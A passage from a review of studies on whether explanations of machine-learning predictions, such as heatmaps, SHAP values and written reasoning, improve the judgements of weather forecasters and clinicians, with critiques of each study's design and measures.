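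Three specialists tried the display in individual interviews. Two were experts in data visualisation, and one worked regularly with data from the weather model. All three said they could identify the features driving a prediction and that the display would help them avoid over-trusting a model. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The weather-data specialist, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions.

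The specialists' comments about over-trust were predictions of their own behaviour. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues didn't test whether the specialists could spot wrong predictions, or compare the display with a single explanation. They also warn that agreement between explanations doesn't make the model correct, since several methods can accurately describe the same bad reasoning. Disagreement is just as hard to act on, because it gives a forecaster a reason to doubt the explanations, but she still has to decide whether to doubt the forecast.

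### Faithful but hard to use

In all three displays, the developers tried to keep the detail manageable with toggles, hover lists or a choice of features. People could still find it easier to see which inputs mattered than to understand why the model made its prediction. The Korean forecasters struggled with heatmaps that had scored well on a faithfulness test.

Kim and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model's inputs, which are radar images that show where rain is falling but not the temperature, moisture or rising air that produced it. A heatmap, however faithful, can therefore highlight only places on the radar image. Forecasters want to know whether a storm will grow or die, which they think about in terms of physical processes. The researchers suggest giving the model more kinds of data, and measuring how complex an explanation is as well as how faithful.

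A more basic difficulty is that even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't improve a bad prediction. As in the invented hail case, a forecaster who spots the flaw still doesn't have a better estimate. A track record requires less work from her because it shows directly how often the model has been right. This may be why the Korean forecasters didn't object to the track records as they did to the heatmaps. It doesn't explain why they expected not to use the confidence maps, which also bear directly on whether to act. Perhaps they weren't used to seeing confidence presented that way, but we can't tell from the published ratings.

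The same group then tried to translate the model's internal calculations into terms that forecasters use. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, describe a tool that finds the three past rain systems most similar to the current one, based on activity inside the neural network. For each, it lists the five most likely rain mechanisms, such as a stationary front or easterly winds, with their probabilities. The researchers chose to show three systems and five mechanisms after interviewing users. The tool is ready for deployment on the Korean weather service's internal network, but they report no ratings from forecasters.

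This should be much easier to read than a heatmap, but translation introduces its own errors. In a check of the tool against human labels, slightly under half of the three closest cases were correct matches. The display also shows forecasters the radar images and mechanisms for those cases but not how well the model forecast them, which they would need to know to decide whether to rely on the model now.

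Melting snow can create a "bright band" on radar that looks like heavy rain. The tool tended to mislabel such cases as convection, the process behind thunderstorms, with almost 100% confidence. The researchers suggest that engineers could use this pattern to find faulty radar data, but a forecaster in a hurry might take the familiar label as confirmation that the heavy rain was real.

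## Forecasting experiments with live weather

None of the trials of prototype displays compared the scores of forecasts made with and without the display. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, made a similar comparison at the 2022 Spring Forecasting Experiment, an annual event at the Hazardous Weather Testbed. Some participants had a machine-learning tool and explanations of its output, and the others had neither. They forecast live weather, so nobody could remember the outcome from a past case.

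### How the experiment worked

Both groups could use the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental physical model that simulates individual storms. Every half hour it starts 18 new simulations, which run up to six hours ahead. The machine-learning tool picks out the storms in those simulations and estimates the probability that each will produce a tornado, hail at least an inch across, or gusts of at least 50 knots (58 mph). Participants could see estimates from two kinds of model, a random forest and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

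On weekday afternoons from 2 May to 3 June, participants drew maps showing the chance of each hazard in two one-hour periods later that day. A 15% contour, for example, enclosed places with at least a 15% chance of the hazard within 25 miles. Participants drew a first version, then spent an hour updating it as new simulations arrived. Forecasters don't issue hourly outlooks like these, which would come between a watch, issued hours ahead, and a warning.

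Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters, whom Flora and colleagues call the experts, and four to six other people, such as researchers and model developers. The study team averaged the other participants' maps into a consensus outlook. They assigned people to groups at random, and participants switched groups during the week, so most experienced both conditions. The groups met in separate video calls.

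### Five numbers for each storm

Participants could click on a storm to open the explanation, a graphic showing five of the tool's inputs. For each input, the graphic marked where the storm's value fell within the range for past storms that had produced the hazard. A forecaster could quickly see, for example, that an input was unusually high even for a hailstorm.

Each hazard had its own set of five inputs, which stayed the same for every storm. Flora and colleagues chose them by combining several rankings of which inputs mattered most overall, then applying their own judgement. The graphic was partly global, because the choice of inputs reflected the model's general behaviour, and partly local, because the values came from the storm on the screen.

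This gives a forecaster context but doesn't explain the prediction, because the graphic had no scores for how much each input raised or lowered the probability. If a sixth input caused an unusually high forecast, the forecaster would not see that input. She would also see the same five inputs for the random forest as for the logistic regression, even when the two models gave the storm different probabilities.

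Even the context was incomplete, because the graphic compared each storm only with storms that had produced the hazard. Wind shear typical of past hailstorms is evidence for hail only if storms without hail usually have different wind shear. Showing the range for storms that did not produce the hazard would let forecasters check this.

### Scoring the outlooks

Flora and colleagues compared the final outlooks with official storm reports, using several scores. One of these, AUC, measures *discrimination*, or how well a forecast separates the places where a hazard occurs from the places where it doesn't. For each probability threshold, researchers calculate the share of places with the hazard that the forecast put above the threshold, and the share of places without the hazard that it also put above the threshold. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and AUC is the area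 under it.

For hail, AUC is also the probability that the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen place where hail fell than for a randomly chosen place where it didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The experts with the tool scored 0.91 for hail, 0.90 for wind and 0.83 for tornadoes, all higher than the scores of the experts without it.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because AUC counts recognising safe places as much as recognising dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, hail falls in 100 of the 10,000 squares on a map, and a forecaster outlines 990 squares, including 90 of those 100. She has outlined 90% of the squares with hail and only 9% of the others, so her AUC is about 0.90, even though no hail fell in 91% of the area she outlined.

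For this reason, Flora and colleagues also used a *performance diagram*, which replaces the second rate with the share of the outlined area where the hazard occurred (9% in the example). For wind and hail, the area under the curve on this diagram was 20–25% larger for experts with the tool than for those without it. For tornadoes it was more than 50% larger, but that figure is much less certain because the forecast periods contained only 70 tornado reports, compared with 815 for wind.

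AUC also doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster could halve all of her probabilities and keep the same score. To check calibration, researchers use a *reliability diagram*, which groups forecasts by probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The experts with the tool were the best calibrated for all three hazards. Hail and wind forecasts were close to the diagonal, although damaging wind happened more often than forecast when participants gave it a chance above 40%.

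### Better outlooks, similar confidence

The next day, participants rated the outlooks from poor to excellent after seeing storm reports, warnings and radar estimates of hail size. For all three hazards, they rated the experts' outlooks significantly higher when the experts had used the tool. The consensus outlooks also got higher ratings with the tool, but those differences could have been due to chance.

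The ratings agree with the scores but are weaker evidence. The paper doesn't mention hiding from the raters which group had drawn each outlook, and some participants rated their own work. The significance test also treats every rating as independent, although many people rated the same few outlooks of the same storms.

The tool seems to have helped partly by drawing attention to places that participants would otherwise have overlooked. On 3 May, it highlighted northwest Ohio, where the physical model's own output gave little sign of severe wind. Experts with the tool included the area in their outlooks, and severe wind reports followed. They outlined nearly ten times as much area that day as the experts without the tool, who badly underestimated the event. On 26 May, however, the experts without the tool outlined six times as much area as those with it, and one expert with the tool drew a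 small area that matched the reports well.

The tool also narrowed the gap between professional forecasters and the other participants. For every hazard, the consensus of the other participants with the tool scored about as well as, or better than, the experts without it. Most participants had used the tool for no more than three days.

Flora and colleagues expected the tool and its explanations to make forecasters more confident. Before learning the actual weather, both groups rated their confidence in their outlooks similarly, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. Measuring only confidence would therefore have missed the improvement in the forecasts. Many participants said the tool made them more confident when it agreed with their expectations and less confident when it didn't. These effects could cancel out on average, and both could be reasonable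 responses to a second opinion.

The researchers had also expected the tool to save work by combining many of the physical model's products into one probability. But participants with the tool reported viewing more products. They often looked at 11 or more, while those without it usually looked at ten or fewer. Flora and colleagues suggest that when the tool highlighted an unexpected area, participants went back to the physical model to check it. That is what a careful forecaster should do, but it takes time. It also offers another possible reason for the better outlooks, since people who look at more evidence may forecast better whatever prompted them to look. (Earlier research that Flora and colleagues cite found no significant link between the number of products viewed and forecast quality.)

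### What participants thought of the explanations

Most participants rated the explanation graphics as at least somewhat useful for every hazard, though slightly less useful than the probabilities. Their written comments were more mixed. Many said the graphics had no effect on their confidence, and many had used them little or not at all, because the graphics were unfamiliar and they didn't know how to use the information to change the map.

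Training alone would not remove that second reason, because a forecaster who learns that a storm's wind shear is high for a hailstorm still has to decide whether to move her contour from 15% to 30%. The tool's probability already accounts for the wind shear, so raising her own forecast because of it would count the same evidence twice.

Some participants reported more confidence in their forecasts, which they often attributed to understanding the tool's inputs better. Others found that the graphics added to information overload. Flora and colleagues write in their summary that some participants found the graphics confusing and occasionally unnecessary.

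The researchers also showed participants a picture of two designs, one showing the same inputs for every storm and one showing inputs chosen for each storm. The storm-specific design was the most common choice, followed by no preference. One participant wanted the fixed inputs in places where strong winds are common and the storm-specific ones where such winds are rare. This makes sense because a list of the usual inputs is most likely to leave out the important one when a storm is unusual. Another participant suggested a single chart with two or three inputs of each kind. But participants saw only a static picture, and some wanted to see the designs during a real event before choosing.

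### Two changes at once

The experiment supports the claim that the tool and its explanations together improved the outlooks. It can't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who had them also had the tool's probabilities. If the experts' average rating rose by half a point, for example, the probabilities might have added all of it and the explanations nothing. The probabilities might also have added 0.3 and the explanations 0.2, or the probabilities might have added 0.7 and the explanations taken away 0.2 by using up time.

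Comparing participants who opened the graphics with those who didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because those who opened them may have been more diligent or facing a harder storm.

If many participants hardly looked at the graphics, as the comments suggest, the graphics probably contributed little to the average improvement. They could still have mattered on a few occasions when the tool was wrong, which is when an explanation should be most valuable, but the paper reports no such occasions.

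Gallo, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *WoFS and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, had used almost the same set-up in spring 2021 to test the Warn-on-Forecast System itself. One group had the system and the other didn't, and neither had explanations. Participants again rated the outlooks of experts with the new guidance significantly higher for all three hazards, but the difference for the consensus outlooks was not significant. Gallo and colleagues note that the preliminary difference in ratings in 2022 was similar in size.

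So new guidance can produce this pattern of results on its own. That doesn't prove it did so in 2022, because the physical model and the machine-learning tool are different products, and both groups in 2022 had the physical model. The objective scores in 2021 were also less consistent. Experts with the system discriminated better for tornadoes at every hour, but experts in both groups gave probabilities for hail and wind that were much too high. On one measure, the consensus outlooks for tornadoes and wind were worse with the system than without it. Gallo and colleagues also describe a day when the system led experts to be more confident about precise areas than was justified by the weather.

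### Peeking, enthusiasm and over-trust

Both groups in 2022 used the same website, and the researchers had no time to build a way to block the control group's access to the tool. They relied on the honour system, with frequent reminders. Anyone in the control group who used the tool would probably have improved that group's outlooks and made the tool look less useful than it was, so cheating can't easily explain the better results of the group that was given the tool.

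The choice of participants is a bigger problem for applying the results elsewhere. As in the TORP trial, forecasters applied to take part, so they were probably more open to new tools than most. They also had few other duties, while a forecaster in a local office may also have to answer the phone and write other forecasts.

Flora and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have over-trusted the tool. The better scores don't rule this out, because complying with an accurate model can raise accuracy. To separate good judgement from compliance, researchers would need to score the tool's own forecasts too. Experts who did better than the tool must have added something, while those who did no better may have just been copying it onto the map. The paper doesn't make this comparison, which would be awkward because the tool gives a probability for each storm and the participants drew probabilities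 for places.

On days when experts with the tool forecast poorly, experts without it did too, so the researchers found no sign that the tool spoiled forecasts that would otherwise have been good. This is somewhat reassuring, but five weeks of weather may be too short a period to detect such an effect.

The scores also measure what Murphy called quality, which is how closely forecasts match the observed weather, and a better outlook does not necessarily mean a better decision. Nobody in the experiment had to warn a town or face the consequences of a false alarm.

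### What forecasters accept from automation

Earlier trials at the testbed recorded in more detail which parts of a model's output forecasters kept. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four years of tests with 30 forecasters, three of whom came twice. The forecasters worked on live and archived storms. They outlined each dangerous area on a map, gave it a probability that could change over the next hour or so, and added a written discussion. From 2015, they could start from an automated first guess, which for severe thunderstorms came from ProbSevere.

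Forecasters could choose how much to leave to the software:

| Level | Outline of the storm | Probability, motion and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Automated unless the forecaster overrides them |
| 3 | Automated | Automated unless the forecaster overrides them |
| 4 | Automated | Automated |

In 2015, forecasters made about 60% of the forecasts entirely by hand, although automation was available. In 2016, they left the outline to the software in more than 80% of forecasts. The guidance had changed little between those years, and Karstens and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the software forecasters used to work with the guidance.

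Forecasters were much less willing to accept the automated probabilities than the automated outlines. They changed the outline in only 10–20% of cases. When they used the automated first guess in 2016, they kept its probability only about 5% of the time. This rose to about 30% in 2017, probably because the software had begun to predict how each storm's probability would change instead of assuming a steady decline.

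Reliance therefore rose sixfold in a year when forecasters got a more plausible forecast, without an explanation of the kind tested in 2022. If developers want forecasters to use a probability, improving it may work better than explaining it. The paper doesn't report whether the probabilities that forecasters substituted were more accurate than the ones they replaced, so the frequent overriding in 2016 could have been under-reliance or good judgment.

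Karstens and colleagues suggested explaining a technique to forecasters as a next step, by showing them its underlying reasoning and the data it had learned from. They hypothesised that this would increase both trust and use. The 2022 graphic was a modest version of that idea that placed each storm among past storms from the training data. Confidence in the outlooks didn't rise significantly, but the hypothesis was about trust in the technique.

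Emergency managers also took part in the trials, making simulated decisions from the forecasts. In 2017, all six gave the forecaster's written discussion the top score for importance and ranked probability lower. Forecasters rewrote the automated text more often than anything else that year. An explanation that helped a forecaster write a clearer discussion could therefore improve an emergency manager's decisions even if it left the forecaster's own probability unchanged, a benefit that forecast scores would not measure.

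### How much time is there to read?

An explanation also has to fit into the forecaster's workload. In *Forecasters’ Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, James, Ling and colleagues (2020) timed the nine forecasters in the 2016 trial as they worked on three archived events, and collected NASA-TLX workload ratings after each one. Workload averaged a little under 50 out of 100, close to the average in published studies from many fields.

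Forecasters took about 163 seconds to update a severe-thunderstorm forecast and about 303 seconds to update a tornado forecast. They said they could comfortably manage four or five areas at a time. Spending 20 seconds reading an explanation would make each thunderstorm update about 12% longer. That may be worthwhile for one puzzling storm, but it is a lot of time to add for every storm on the map.

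Workload averaged 58 for tornadoes, 44 for severe thunderstorms and 47 for lightning. Only the tornado forecasters had no automated guidance, but their higher workload may also reflect the hazard, since tornadoes are more dangerous, faster to develop and harder to pin down. The results from individual events suggest that the hazard matters a great deal. In the two events with several tornadoes, the tornado forecasters had the highest workload, at 72 and 62. In the third event, where tornadoes were not a serious threat, their workload was only 40, lower than the 48 for severe thunderstorms, even without automation. There were only nine forecasters, so each of these averages comes from very few people.

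Forecasters described automation as both a help and a burden. The automated probabilities helped them decide which storms to examine first. But the software sometimes merged two storms without warning, and a forecaster could return to a storm and find her work on it gone. During the trial, the developers added a blue outline that showed a proposed merger and let the forecaster accept or block it. Forecasters liked the outline, which they could take in at a glance and which appeared when they had a choice to make. The 2022 graphic required more reading and was less clearly tied to a choice.

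James and colleagues also found that much of the effort came from finding the same place on two screens. An explanation in a separate window would add to that effort.

### The missing third group

A third group, given the tool's probabilities but no explanations, would separate the effects of the two, which the 2022 experiment could not do. Comparing this group with the control group would show the effect of the probabilities, and comparing it with the group that had the full tool would show the effect of the explanations.

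Researchers could run the third group on the same afternoons as the other two, so that all three faced the same storms. They would need to give participants separate logins instead of relying on the honour system. The software could then also record who opened an explanation, how long they looked at it and whether they changed their map afterwards. A workload questionnaire would help show whether any improvement was worth the effort.

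Explanations probably have a smaller effect than the probabilities, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many days of weather. If five weeks is just enough to detect the benefit of the tool, detecting an explanation effect half that size would take about 20 weeks, or four springs of five weeks each.

A more efficient design would show each forecaster explanations for a random half of the storms. This would give many more comparisons per day and compare each forecaster with herself. But what she learns from one storm's explanation may change how she treats the next storm, which would make the effect of the explanations harder to measure.

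Flora and colleagues planned to add more context to the graphics and to try other local and global explanations. Work at the testbed has since moved towards new forecast models. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025), the plan for that year's event, lists 25 formal evaluations, none of which tests an explanation. Five concern AI weather models, including one that imitates the Warn-on-Forecast System using a fraction of the computing power. Others compare machine-learning forecasts of severe weather several days ahead.

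## Randomised and comparative studies with clinicians and other experts

Medical researchers have compared participants who see a model's output alone with participants who see the same output with an explanation. The forecasting experiments lack this comparison.

Among these studies, those of risk prediction and treatment decisions are the better guide to forecasting. A nurse who estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack is predicting something that hasn't happened yet, as a forecaster does with hail, while a radiologist who looks for a lesion on an X-ray is judging whether something is already there. However, the clearest improvements have come from diagnosis and inspection.

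### Estimating the risk of a heart attack

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, recruited healthcare workers online and analysed the answers of 28 (20 nurses, five doctors and three people in other healthcare jobs). Each participant read a patient's medical history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw a model's prediction and then gave a second estimate. They did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted the past conditions that had most influenced the model and showed conditions that the patient didn't have but would have changed the prediction.

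When participants saw only the prediction, their median weight of advice (how far they moved towards the model's answer) was 0, so at least half of them didn't change their estimates. With the explanation, the median was 0.31. The model predicted a heart attack for every patient, which the researchers counted as 100%. A weight of 0.31 would therefore move someone from 50% to about 65%.

However, participants' stated trust, intention to use the system and confidence in their estimates did not differ significantly between the two versions. Many participants were dissatisfied with the explanation, and one doctor said that it made the decision "lengthy and arduous".

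It is harder to say whether the explanation improved anyone's judgement, because Panigutti and colleagues used only patients whose heart attacks the model had predicted correctly. Moving towards the model's prediction therefore always made a participant's estimate more accurate. An explanation that was merely persuasive would have produced the same result as one that helped people judge the prediction. The researchers suggest testing wrong predictions next. Their formula for advice-taking also ignores the direction of a change, so a participant who lowered her estimate after seeing the prediction would still count as having taken the advice.

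The version without an explanation also gave unusually little information, only a yes or a no. One doctor wanted to know how likely the heart attack was. If the model had given a probability, as ProbSevere does, participants might have moved further toward its forecast even without an explanation.

### Doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a larger study of treatment decisions, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found no such effect. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose how much fluid to give over the next hour and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

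After four practice cases, each doctor worked on 12 patients. For some patients the doctor saw only the medical data, and for others the doctor also saw what colleagues had prescribed in similar cases. For the rest, the doctor saw a model's suggested doses, either alone or with a list of the five most important inputs.

Explaining the model's suggestions affected neither doctors' prescriptions nor their speed. Without an explanation, the suggestions changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. With the explanation, the average change was 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount with and without the explanation, and doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition.

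Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who rated them higher did not follow the explained suggestions more closely than those who rated them lower. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by experts' own reports.

The content of the explanation may account for much of this result. The model sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The explanation listed the five inputs on which a patient was closest to the group's average. It therefore showed why the model put the patient in that group, but not why it suggested those doses. A doctor who thought the fluid dose was too high couldn't use the explanation to check it. Several participants also said the listed inputs didn't seem physiologically plausible.

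The researchers couldn't score the prescriptions as right or wrong, because doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give in sepsis. Their results show how much the model influenced doctors, but not whether patients would have done better.

An explanation can also make a decision feel harder. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports that clinicians rated cases as more difficult when they had AI treatment recommendations and explanations. One clinician had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, then found that the chart listed a change in a blood test instead. The paper suggests that such surprises led clinicians to consider more factors. That could improve a decision about one puzzling patient, but a forecaster with four storms to watch may not have time for it. (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) did find that the type of display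 affected how clinicians rated the AI's effect on their confidence.)

### From attribution scores to clinical language

SHAP, the method used to produce the scores for the Canton storm, runs a model with many combinations of inputs and measures how much the prediction changes when each input is added. An input's SHAP value is the average of those changes and can be positive or negative.

Researchers who build risk models for heart surgery now routinely report SHAP values, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review. The review warns that such explanations only approximate the model, can be unstable and don't describe causes. For example, if a surgeon sees that low urine output raised a patient's predicted risk of kidney injury, she can't conclude that increasing the urine output would protect the kidneys.

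*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether doctors respond more to SHAP values accompanied by an interpretation in clinical terms. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products made decisions with three versions of a support system, in varying order. One version showed only the result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third showed the result, the chart and a clinical interpretation.

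Doctors accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation. Among senior doctors, the average weight of advice was 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with the SHAP chart, and 0.73 with both the chart and the interpretation. Among residents, the chart raised the average less, from 0.51 to 0.59, and adding the interpretation raised it to 0.73. Mid-level doctors already gave the result alone an average weight of 0.61, and the increases for that group could have been due to chance.

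This fits the practical meaning that weather forecasters gave to "explainable". But *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and higher acceptance improves decisions only if the advice is good. The written interpretation also always came with the chart, so it might have worked equally well on its own.

Clinicians may want different explanations for different cases. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study with cardiovascular staff, most interviewees liked SHAP for a quick overview. For predictions that seemed uncertain, they also wanted counterfactual explanations, which show how the prediction would change if an input were different. CIMSS did this kind of calculation for the Canton storm when it set the cloud's growth rate to zero.

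### Deliberately bad advice

To test whether explanations protect experts when a model is wrong, as developers hope, researchers have to give the experts some bad advice. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) did this on purpose with a tool that helps clinicians choose antidepressants. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not protect the clinicians from the tool's poor recommendations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the same experiment as evidence that explanations of wrong predictions can make treatment decisions worse.

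One possible reason is that doctors don't turn to the explanation when they see something odd. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked while they treated simulated patients. Each physician assessed six sepsis cases using patient data and a mannequin, while an experimenter played the nurse and asked for a prescription. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe.

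The physicians looked at unsafe recommendations significantly more than at safe ones, but they didn't look noticeably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness also didn't match how much they had looked at them. Looking doesn't directly measure thinking, though, and a doctor may be able to reject an absurd dose without reading the reasons for it.

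Advice does influence doctors in such simulations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that physicians changed 105 of 228 prescriptions (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their initial doses varied widely even though they had the same information. Physicians whose initial doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital couldn't use unusual prescribing to identify the doctors who most need protection from it.

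A biased model, which repeats the same kind of mistake, should be easier to catch than one that makes scattered mistakes. Suppose a model has learned to predict pneumonia in almost every elderly patient. A chart that lists age as by far the largest contribution would give a doctor good reason for doubt. But a heatmap of the chest X-ray can't show the patient's age as a separate input, and it may highlight the lungs, where the doctor would expect the evidence to be.

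An explanation can therefore reveal a bias only if it includes the input responsible and the expert knows that this input shouldn't matter so much. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations were ineffective at exposing spurious correlations, patterns that a model has learned from its training data but that have no real connection with the outcome. The heatmap that highlighted the edge of the Korean radar's coverage presents the same difficulty.

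### Heatmaps for defects and lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that explanations improved experts' decisions in two experiments, neither of which involved predicting risk. In the first, workers at a Siemens electronics factory each checked 200 product images for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

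In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a model's score from 0 to 100, either alone or with a heatmap. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of participants' accuracy on defective products (or X-rays with lesions) and their accuracy on sound products (or clear X-rays).

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
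|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers rely on the model more appropriately, following more of its correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones. About 73% of the workers with heatmaps also did better than the model alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

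The radiologists' improvement looks more like compliance. With heatmaps, they followed more of the model's correct predictions but also more of its wrong ones, though the increase for wrong predictions may be due to chance. Because the model was usually right, following it more often raised their accuracy, as it did for the invented forecaster with the strong hail model.

The factory workers had an easier check to make than the radiologists, because a faint shadow on a lung can remain ambiguous even when a radiologist knows where to look. The heatmap marked the suspected fault, and every worker had a picture of a faultless product for comparison, so a missing component would be obvious once the worker looked at the right spot. This check is similar to tracing the path in Fok and Weld's maze. Workers spent about five seconds on each image with or without heatmaps, so it took no extra time.

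The heatmaps reduced false alarms but not missed lesions. The balanced accuracies imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with heatmaps, compared with 68% without them, but both groups missed about 10% of lesions. The X-ray model alone missed about 29%, and a heatmap is unlikely to lead a radiologist to a lesion that the model has overlooked. Similarly, a forecaster who mainly fears missing a tornado would gain little from an explanation that only helped her dismiss false alarms.

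In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to find arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. The scorers worked without a model, with an unexplained model, and with a transparent version that could show the model's confidence and the signals behind each detection. They received the model's help either from the start or as a check after they had finished scoring.

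When scorers used the model as a final check, the transparent version improved their median performance at finding individual arousals by about 30% over the version without explanations. Most scorers preferred to have the model's help from the start, which was faster than using it as a final check. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The developers had set the model to miss as few arousals as possible, even if it marked some false ones. A scorer can check a false mark and delete it, but she would have to search the whole recording to find a missed arousal. This setting probably made the explanations more useful, because it made many of the model's errors visible to the scorer.

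The result is tentative because the study had only eight participants and the transparent version added several kinds of information at once. The benefit may have come from the confidence scores rather than the attributions. Kraft and colleagues also found that scorers with AI help did better than unaided scorers when judged by the clinical standard used to train the model. Agreeing with the model would tend to raise a person's score on that standard, whether or not they understood the explanation.

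### Written reasons for a diagnosis

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which should be easier to read than a heatmap. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, using a short description and at least one scan for each patient.

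The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to one of four groups. One group had no help, and each of the others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

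However, GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and 15 in the brief format. Radiologists may therefore have done better with step-by-step reasoning partly because the advice they received was more accurate. The 2022 forecasting experiment had the same problem.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of the model's correctness. The step-by-step format still did better than the brief one after they adjusted for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But they found no significant benefit when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this second analysis excludes the cases where the model's help mattered most. It also includes fewer cases, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

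When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time whether the explanation was brief or step-by-step, so the longer reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed the model's wrong first choice 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a long list can look complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. This matters for developers of forecasting displays, because one of the Korean tools lists five likely rain mechanisms for each similar past case.

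In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked each of 153 primary care doctors to diagnose 12 skin conditions from photographs. The doctors could type up to three diagnoses for each condition. All of them saw a model's prediction and confidence. Depending on their group, they received either no explanation or one of three kinds: a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a version of GPT-4.

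Without the model, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. The difference could be due to chance, but none of the explanations did better than the prediction alone.

Wrong predictions hardly reduced the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. (Lay participants, who had an easier task, were more easily misled, especially by written explanations.) But doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time have few correct answers to lose. Even with the model's help, the diagnosis they put first was right about a third of the time, although the model was right in about 79% of cases. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may therefore just have been reluctance to put the model's answer first.

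By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected incorrect AI advice about a skin problem. General medical expertise may not be enough to catch errors in a specialist's task.

The timing of the model's answer also matters. Xu and colleagues asked some doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the model's answer and showed others the answer from the start. They counted a doctor as deferential if she was never right when the model was wrong. Among doctors with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the model's answer came first. This measure is crude because each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions. The result is still a concern for weather services, since forecasters usually see the guidance before they commit to an answer.

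### Different responses to the same explanation

Average results can mask large differences between experts. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image, which is a measurement rather than a prediction of risk. The clinicians judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images from the model's training data.

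The model's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The explanations always came last, so practice could also have contributed to it.

Clinicians responded very differently to explanations. One agreed with the model's estimate 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians were less accurate with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

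Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more. In the intensive-care study, by contrast, ratings of usefulness didn't match behaviour. But that study compared ratings with how closely doctors followed the advice, not with how much they improved, and a clinician can benefit from an explanation by following the model less.

In this case, however, most clinicians would have done better to follow the model more, since its average error was only 9.4 days. With explanations, under-reliance was still about twice as common as over-reliance, and average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, though not significantly. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's comparisons didn't match their own way of judging age.

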